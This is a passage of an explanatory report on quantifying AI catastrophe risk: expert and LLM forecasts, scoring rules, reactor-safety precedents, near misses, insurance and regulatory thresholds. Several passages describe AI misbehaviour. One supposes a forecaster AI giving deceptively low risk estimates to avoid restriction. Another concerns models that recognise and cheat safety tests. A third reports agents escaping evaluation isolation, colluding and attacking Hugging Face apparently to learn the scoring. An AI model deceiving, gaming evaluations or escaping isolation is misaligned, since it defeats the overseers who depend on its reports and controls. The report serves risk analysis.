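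Another large study had far more alarming results than the institute's panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, held in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause such harm would be 85% or more.

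That study defined catastrophe much more broadly than the institute does. A million deaths would qualify, about one eight-hundredth of the institute's threshold, and so would $100 billion of damage or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The study also took the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, while the institute reports medians, and the example of five invented experts above shows how much that choice can change the result. The 18 risks also overlap, since one attack could count as a cyberattack, a security failure and a misuse of dangerous capabilities.

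The way researchers ask for a number can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one version of the question and one in 15 million with another. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers says that their answers have also been sensitive to framing, so AI Impacts asks some questions in several ways.

### Using language models as experts

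The Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. Every week, language models search the web, read what they find and submit probabilities with brief reasons, and the dashboard shows the median probability (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

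For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the four answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is halfway between the middle two, so the 6% on the dashboard would be the same if Opus 5 had answered 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.25%. Both are more than twice the experts' 2%. The gap is almost entirely about AI. AIRO gives 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause and the experts 4.2%, so subtracting the AI figures leaves 2.5% and 2.2%. (Medians do not subtract exactly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

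Murray and colleagues gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each of them. For the probability that an attacker completes a step, its answers were on average within 6% of the human experts' and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three inputs that are each 70% lower than the humans' gives a product 37 times smaller, which helps explain why the humans' total was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

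The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five were the same model. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that using several personas brought little or no improvement in two small trials. It recommends combining models from different families instead.

Nobody yet knows whether the humans or the simulated experts were closer on ransomware. There is more evidence on ordinary forecasting questions, much of it from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters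 scored 0.081 and the best language model tested scored 0.101. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much this means. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams that update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts are old and planned a new round for autumn 2026. In every comparison Metaculus ran between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots.

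ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction-market price for some of its questions, and they can do well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, people or machines, had clearly beaten that price. Forecasters of human extinction have no useful market price to copy, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

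The difference in cost is much clearer. The most successful bot makers in one Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question, and at that rate the 50 ransomware questions would cost about $70. Researchers can also ask a model the same questions again a week later. Murray and colleagues used simulated experts because their nine models needed thousands of estimates, which no panel of busy specialists would provide.

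### The problem of asking AI about AI

Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about AI risk, and AIRO's models can also search for published forecasts. If they find the expert panel's 2% estimate and adjust it in light of the news, their answer partly repeats the panel's opinion. Agreement between AIRO and the experts would then be poor evidence that either was right.

A more serious difficulty is that the forecaster is the kind of system being assessed. An AI system that had its own goals and understood that a high estimate might lead governments to restrict it would have a reason to give a low one. A reassuring answer would be weak evidence because a deceptive model would give it too, which is similar to Bradley's objection to tests before release. A model without hidden goals can also be biased, because its developer's training affects how it talks about AI risk,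 and only two companies made all four of AIRO's original models.

Human experts also have conflicts of interest, since some work for AI companies and others for organisations that exist because of the risk. But a panel can include people with opposing interests, and their errors are less likely to coincide than those of models trained on similar text. An analyst could reduce these problems with language models by using models from more developers, including older models that are less capable of strategic deception, and by checking whether small changes in the question alter the answers.

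The circularity matters more for some questions than for others. Estimates of ransomware losses can eventually be compared with real losses, which would reveal whether a model's figures were consistently low. For loss of control, the models' answers are least trustworthy in the case where an error would matter most.

### What short-run accuracy shows about distant risks

A good record on questions about next month shows that a forecaster can find evidence, weigh it and avoid overconfidence. It shows much less about how well they estimate small probabilities, because the Brier score hardly penalises errors in those estimates. The expected penalty for forecasting q when the true probability is p is (q − p)². Someone who says 0.1% when the truth is 2% is wrong by a factor of 20, but the penalty is only 0.00036. Someone who says 70% when the truth is 75% gets a penalty of 0.0025, about seven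 times as much. Two forecasters could therefore have almost the same score but give very different probabilities for rare events.

With enough rare events, the difference between a 2% forecast and a 0.1% forecast would become visible. If 150 independent events each have a 2% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, which would be evidence against a forecaster who had said 0.1% for each. But we can observe only once whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. If there has been none by the end of 2030, forecasters who gave it a 0.3% chance by then and those who gave it 1% will both have been right to expect none.

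Short-run questions about AI are more relevant, since the experts' estimates depend heavily on how quickly it improves, but forecasters' record on them is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters underestimated the year's best score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but overestimated the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, predicting 88% when the actual figure was 81%. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave open whether a system with those abilities would escape control, and no past case can settle that.

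Researchers can look for nearer events that would change people's minds about distant ones. In one project, they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions meant to identify such events. Judging by eight superforecasters' conditional forecasts, the project's questions that would be settled in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction by 2100 as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

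With a similar approach, a test result can serve as a warning of higher risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, these are risks of about 3% and 14%. Testers can check whether AI has gained the abilities long before anyone could check either probability.

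## Can the numbers be trusted?

Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against what happens until it is too late to help, whereas a forecast of ransomware losses can be compared with the real losses a year later. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore numerical forecasts of catastrophe. Others reply that governments have to decide what to do about AI anyway, and that a rough estimate with its reasoning written down is better than an unstated hunch. The two sides often have different uses in mind for the same number.

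### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways:

- by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does with past accidents among similar drivers
- by calculating from a theory, as scientists do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a huge one should occur
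- by giving a personal judgement and pointing to a good record on other questions

They think past cases, theory and forecasters' track records all fail as grounds for estimating the risk of human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. No theory covers those questions either. A good track record on other subjects isn't enough, just as few people would believe a successful election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

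The Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities, so a track record may also fail to expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event: an exact one, who always reports it, and a cautious one, who never gives a figure below 1%. The cautious forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the exact one had the better Brier score.

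That figure is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions affect their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, of which only about 800 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The cautious forecaster would have given 1% to all 800, implying that eight would happen, when only about four would. No such series of events exists for AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds there.

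Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing open models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't object to companies using these forecasts privately, and they see a role in policy for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. They also doubt that a probability of doom is much use to policymakers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%.

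*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to cite. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed figures from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

Both works discuss the worry that a disaster, however unlikely, could justify almost any precaution if it is imagined to be large enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities, so this answer will not persuade them.

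Narayanan and Kapoor's own position has a similar gap. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's more general advice, to choose policies that work well across a wide range of risk estimates, does not depend on this claim.

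Another reader points out that people who give a probability of doom rarely specify what they assume will be done to prevent it. A scientist can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes. Forecasters can't do the same for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. Two forecasters who both say 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work. Forecasters who write out a model can at least make their assumption explicit, as in the nine cyber models, which held defences fixed.

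### When nobody can list the outcomes

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has thought of some of the possible harms from frontier AI, and that probability loses much of its meaning without a list of outcomes. Drug regulators don't have this problem when they worry that a new medicine might damage the liver. They already know what liver damage looks like and how doctors treat it, so they only have to find out how often the medicine causes it.

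This objection is strong against any claim to have calculated the whole risk, but weaker against a probability for one broad event, such as AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Every possible future either includes that event or does not, so a forecaster can assign it a probability without listing the ways it might happen. But an analyst who reaches the figure by adding up scenarios will leave out any that are not on the list. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts similarly concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk.

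*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to lengthen the list of catastrophes. It divides them into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and write another story. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should stop a writer's enthusiasm for a story from raising the estimate of its probability.

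However, adding details to a story makes it less likely. An attack on a particular street at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday will almost certainly not happen, although an attack of that general kind might. The underwriters therefore need to know what range of events each story represents. If they estimate the probability of only the literal story, the probabilities of even a thousand stories could add up to almost zero.

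Loss of control is especially hard to quantify because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, there is no agreed list of the steps leading to it, there are no past catastrophes, and there are no mature tests of how inclined a model is to resist control. Researchers could in time agree on the steps and improve the tests. Until then, it makes sense to quantify the risk of cyberattacks first, since analysts have decades of data on them.

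Lohn suggests reporting ignorance separately instead of hiding it inside a probability. Imagine a die with three visible sides, one showing a star and two blank. The other three sides are unknown. There are three reasonable answers to slightly different questions:

- *Belief*, the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because one side out of six definitely has one.
- *Plausibility*, what remains after removing the evidence against, is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank.
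- *Probability*, if the visible sides are typical, is 1/3.

The same distinction applies to a 25% probability of extinction. One expert might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another might have very little evidence either way and be 0.1% certain that it will happen, 0.3% certain that it won't and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. In both cases, a quarter of the evidence favours extinction, so both experts would say 25%. But the plausibility of extinction is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

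Lohn's extra questions would show whether experts disagree about the evidence or only about how to fill the gaps in it. The answers would be just as subjective, and a government given a range of 0.1% to 99.7% would still have to decide what to do.

### What happened to the reactor estimates

Nuclear engineers went through much of this dispute in the 1970s. A US government study in 1957 had estimated how bad a large reactor accident could be, but experts then thought they could not estimate how likely one was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated both. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that one official, Hanauer, had wondered beforehand whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how".

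The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Operating experience could not confirm this, because even by 1978 the largest commercial reactors had accumulated only about 300 reactor-years. A statistician who saw no melts in 300 reactor-years could say with 95% confidence only that the annual chance per reactor was below about 1%, which is 200 times the study's figure. The rest of the case depended on fault trees, event trees and data about individual parts.

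After a long controversy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a group that included both critics and defenders of the study. In their report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that:

- the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its results, although they could not tell by how much
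- the data were often inadequate and some of the statistical methods were wrong
- the study had not dealt adequately with common causes, which can make several safeguards fail together
- fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people might matter more than the study had concluded
- outsiders could hardly follow the calculations, and the peer review was inadequate
- the executive summary, the part that most people read, described the report poorly and played down the uncertainty

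They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The study's weak treatment of common causes lowered the estimate, but it also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and this raised it. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

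Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, however, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed with Lewis that the study understated the uncertainty, finding the error range too small by a factor of 13.

The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, a campaign group, quotes the NRC as also saying that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

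Yet Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. (One member doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a very low probability of a core melt.) They wrote that even without good data, analysts could use the method to find out how accidents might unfold, provided nobody pressed them to quantify what they could not. The study had already led engineers to fix a valve problem that it had identified as the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one type of reactor.

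Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's ranking of accidents. The study had found that small leaks of coolant, disturbances in normal operation and human errors contributed much of the risk. Six months later, all three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. A disturbance led to a leak through a stuck valve, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted.

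The accident is, however, a reason to suspect that the overall estimate was too low, though one accident cannot prove it wrong. If the chance of a melt were one in 20,000 a year for each reactor, the chance of one in 500 reactor-years would be about 2.5%.

Regulators kept using the method. A later study of five plants updated the 1975 work, and the NRC expected the new study to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents. This time the NRC commissioned a peer review of the draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the method is also used to judge how serious an actual event was, such as the discovery that an emergency pump had been broken for some time.

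The precedent supports building models of AI risk before the data are good, and publishing them in a form that critics can check. It gives less support to a single figure for the probability of catastrophe. Reactor analysts could at least collect failure data on valves and pumps. Lewis and colleagues accepted that personal judgement can also be accurate, citing racetrack odds, but those odds come from people with long experience of horse races. Cybersecurity experts have similar experience with ordinary attacks, but nobody has it with superintelligence.

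### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Suppose a developer calculates that its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. That is the right figure only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for mistakes with this formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

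If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so even if the developer reduced its own figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

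A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They separate three kinds of mistake:

- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.
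- *Model.* Designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out one of the reactions.
- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

Long arguments are especially vulnerable to mistakes. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists put the chance that it would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

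The argument did contain a flaw, which two researchers noticed only after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same is true of the fact that AI has not wiped out humanity so far.

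A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. In the developer's case, if each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only once in 10,000 times. If the risk when both fail is still 1%, the total risk falls to about two in a million. A developer might argue that its model cannot carry out an attack and, separately, that its safeguards would stop one. But these arguments are not independent if both depend on tests that the model could recognise and cheat.

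One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is so in general, but when the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be much further above it than below it. For the much higher estimates common in AI, correcting for possible mistakes can raise or lower the figure. For example, the 2026 bow tie gives a 12.8% chance of losing control. If its reasoning has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 2%, the total falls to about 7%. The argument therefore mainly weakens claims that a system is very safe.

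Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. The 1% figures are guesses, but a developer who wants others to believe in a one-in-a-million risk has to give some reason to think that mistakes are rarer, or less dangerous, than those figures imply. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Someone who thought their method was 90% likely to be mistaken would still put the developer's risk at about 11 in a million rather than one in a million.

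### Testing a model without a catastrophe

Insurers test models of flood risk against records of past floods. AI researchers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to test their models against. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop did not resolve this problem, but that participants suggested several partial tests.

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result moves. If raising an input from 10% to 40% hardly affects the result, an error in that input does not matter much. Analysts can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the figures. A model could pass both tests and still be wrong, for instance by omitting the most likely route to disaster.

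*Partial validation* tests one step of a risk model. Suppose the model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one stage of a cyberattack from 30% to 45%. Researchers could give novices that task under controlled conditions, half with AI and half without. The trial would have to be fairly large. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 13 percentage points either way. With 400 in each, it would be about seven.

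Analysts can also compare *several models* built on different assumptions. Similar results should raise confidence, and if the results differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. Jackson and colleagues note that models may agree on which safeguard would help most even when their estimates of the total damage are far apart. They cite weather forecasters, who combine models and give more weight to those likely to predict well. Models of AI catastrophe have no record of past predictions from which to set such weights. Several also use figures from the same few reports, so similar results may be only weak evidence that the models are right.

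### Near misses as evidence

Near misses offer a further test. Suppose an inspector finds that the pressure switch on the tank from the first section is stuck. The tank hasn't burst, but the failure of any one of three other parts could now cause a rupture that previously required two failures. According to the fault tree, the stuck switch raises the chance of a rupture from 35 in a million to about 195 in a million, which gives the inspector a measure of how serious the discovery is.

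Near misses can also show that an input is wrong. The fault tree uses an assumed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a pressure switch. If inspectors checked 10,000 similar tanks and found 20 stuck switches, they would know that this rate was much too low, even though no tank had burst.

AI developers have begun to have near misses of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

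The incident is evidence about one input to models of loss of control, the chance that isolation fails. In the 2026 bow tie, that chance was 60% for a sealed environment, based partly on a role-playing game. A real failure is better evidence, but estimating a rate from it requires knowing how many similar evaluations there were in which isolation held. The 700 agents do not count as 700 separate failures, because they were acting together.

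An invented example shows how much an analyst could learn from past evaluations. Suppose a developer has run 200 comparable evaluations. Before seeing the results, the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that isolation fails on average once in 10,000 evaluations and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The chance of at least one failure in 200 evaluations is about 2% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one. If isolation failed at least once, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to about 83% by Bayes' rule.

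This would justify a large change to one link in the chain, but it would not show how likely agents are to resist being shut down, or to cause a catastrophe if they did. There is also no agreed way to measure how close the July incident came to disaster. The inspector could get such a measure from the fault tree. For loss of control, analysts with different models would give different answers, which is the difficulty Carlucci and colleagues describe.

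Near misses are useful only if people hear about them, and Jackson and colleagues find that those involving AI are poorly documented. Workshop participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share such information directly with regulators. A similar system for AI would also need to record how many evaluations and deployments went well, because analysts could not calculate a rate from the near misses alone.

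### Pricing AI catastrophes like terrorism

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government required certain insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism and agreed to pay most of the losses above a threshold. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government adapt part of this programme to AI.

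The relevant part is an annual "data call". The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and each insurer estimates what its customers would claim. An independent body collects the answers and passes on anonymous totals. The 2026 scenario combined the destruction of several data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

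Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers could do the same for AI because much of the damage would be familiar. A power cut costs a factory about the same whether or not the attackers used AI. Estimating the damage would also give the government a reason to think about countermeasures in advance, which could be worthwhile even if the estimates were poor.

However, as *Dark Speculation* notes, the data call covers mainly losses. An insurer also needs a probability to set a price. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants would cost more than $240 billion. If the chance of that attack is one in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is more than $240 million a year, but if the chance is one in 100,000, it is more than $2.4 million. An insurer cannot work out from the data call which figure to base its price on.

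This weakens another of the proposal's claims, that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. An underwriter who estimates only the cost of a catastrophe doesn't judge how plausible it is. The government would also have to ask for probabilities, as *Dark Speculation* recommends, and all the objections above would apply to them.

The growth of terrorism insurance since 2001 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the government bears most of the largest losses. For AI, EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on large losses, and that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. Insurance cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The proposal best suits severe but limited disasters, such as the failure of a cloud provider, where insurers' knowledge of costs would fill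 a gap.

### What each use of a number requires

An estimate can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose the annual loss from one kind of attack is $10 million in one model and $200 million in another. In both models, better filters would prevent 40% of the loss and staff training 10%. A company choosing between filters and training at equal cost should pick the filters, whichever model is right.

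Suppose the filters cost $6 million a year. They would prevent $4 million of losses according to one model and $80 million according to the other, so the company cannot tell whether they are worth buying. If a regulator had capped the annual loss at $50 million, the company would also not know whether it was complying.

| Use | What the number has to get right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking risks or safeguards | The order | Models with different assumptions that agree on the order, and a sensitivity analysis |
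| Budgeting | Roughly how much harm the money would prevent | Data or trials for the most important inputs, and an honest range |
| Setting a limit and checking against it | Whether the risk could exceed the limit | A cautious upper estimate that allows for missing scenarios, reviewed by outsiders |
| Declaring a system safe | That the whole risk is small, including the risk of faulty reasoning | Several independent arguments, and a record of tests and near misses that could have proved them wrong |

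*Ranking* safeguards is the least demanding use of the numbers, but it is biased towards safeguards against attacks that people have already thought of, because risk models cover only those. A general safeguard, such as the ability to withdraw an AI model quickly, may look less valuable than it is because much of its benefit lies in scenarios that nobody has modelled.

*Budgeting* is feasible for some cyber risks, where analysts have data on past losses and can run trials. The precision needed depends on the decision. If a safeguard costs $1 million and the lowest credible estimate of its benefit is $4 million, a company can buy it without knowing whether the true benefit is $4 million or $80 million.

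Jackson and colleagues note that a lower bound may be adequate for setting priorities, but enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. A lower bound cannot show that a system is under the threshold, so regulators can more easily use most current models of AI risk to justify stopping a system than to justify approving it.

Declaring a system safe requires the most evidence, for the reason Ord and colleagues give. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% if a developer's reasoning is faulty. To claim a risk of about one in a million, the developer has to show that the chance of faulty reasoning is no more than about one in 10,000. The Reactor Safety Study could not have met that standard, even with data on valves and pumps, and no published estimate of the risk of losing control of AI comes close to meeting it.

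## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reporting it

The owner of the pressure tank could compare an estimated risk with a limit. AI developers rarely have such an estimate, and no regulator has given them a limit. They mostly decide whether the risk is acceptable by testing what a model can do, and then have to justify the decision to people who cannot see much of the evidence.

### Limits on harm in nuclear power and aviation

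*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In these four older industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they are within the limit. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, wants each reactor's chance of core damage to stay below 10⁻⁴ a year, and its chance of a large radioactive release below 10⁻⁶. France's figure for core damage is 10⁻⁵. If 100 reactors each just met the American figure, there would be about a 1% chance every year of core damage at one of them.

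These figures are based on a judgement about harm. Under a policy the NRC adopted in 1986, the risk that someone living near a plant will die promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Analysts can compare a probabilistic risk assessment with a limit on core damage more easily than with a limit on deaths, so the NRC uses the core damage limit as a stand-in. These limits are goals, and a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its licence.

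Aviation regulators allow less probability as the consequences get worse. For large aircraft, the limit per flight hour is about 10⁻⁵ for a "major" failure condition, 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the aircraft. European guidance explains where the last figure came from:

1. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours.
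2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. An aircraft might have about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, so each gets a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹.

The figure of 100 was an arbitrary assumption, but the method starts from a total for the whole aircraft and divides it up. A separate rule says that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. The pressure tank would break that rule, because its motor relay can cause a rupture by itself.

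British nuclear regulators rely less on fixed numbers. An operator has to reduce risks until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, a principle called ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Suppose preventing a death is worth £2 million. A £100,000 valve that would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths has a benefit of £200,000, so the operator must fit it even if the plant is already very safe. A £10 million wall that would prevent an expected 0.001 deaths has a benefit of £2,000, so the operator can leave it out. Behrens and Özcan point out that the regulator has to judge each plant individually.

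### What is lost when capability stands in for risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and during development as well if the capability is Critical.

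The severity of the harm is explicit here, but its likelihood is not, and likelihood depends heavily on who has access to the model. Take two invented models, and suppose that one user in 10 million tries to make a weapon each year:

| | Model above the threshold | Model just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 vetted scientists | 100 million members of the public |
| Expected attempts a year | 0.0005 | 10 |
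| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.00001 | 0.05 |

The second model is 5,000 times as dangerous as the first, yet only the first triggers extra safeguards. (Vetting would probably make the gap wider still.)

Nobody adds up the risk from all AI developers. If ten developers each ran a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be almost 10%. An aircraft manufacturer has to fit all its failure conditions into one allowance, but AI developers have no total limit to share. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be reasonable if the competitor's system has already made the harm possible, but it means the standard for acceptable risk can loosen as the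 total risk rises.

Capability thresholds are useful mainly for a practical reason: a developer can test a model before release but can only guess how many people will try to misuse it. One could derive the capability threshold from a limit on harm. If society would accept at most 0.001 successes a year from the public model, and there were ten attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success could be no more than 0.01%. The developer would set the threshold at the test result corresponding to that chance. The Bayesian-network proposal described earlier goes further and directly estimates whether the risk has passed its limit. Under either approach, the threshold would change with the number of users, and somebody would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

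### What the EU code and California's SB 53 require

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers that sign must write scenarios, model how they could lead to harm, and estimate the harm's probability and severity.

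The code allows the estimate to be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and its content can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The code's examples include a single word ("moderate"), a pair of ratings ("unlikely" and "high"), and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore comply with either a Monte Carlo simulation or a one-word rating, provided that its methods were state of the art. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which methods meet that standard.

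The code also requires developers to define tiers of risk and state which are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, and developers must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for later changes. So although the code requires developers to estimate risk, they can still decide whether it is acceptable based on the model's capabilities.

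California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

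- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

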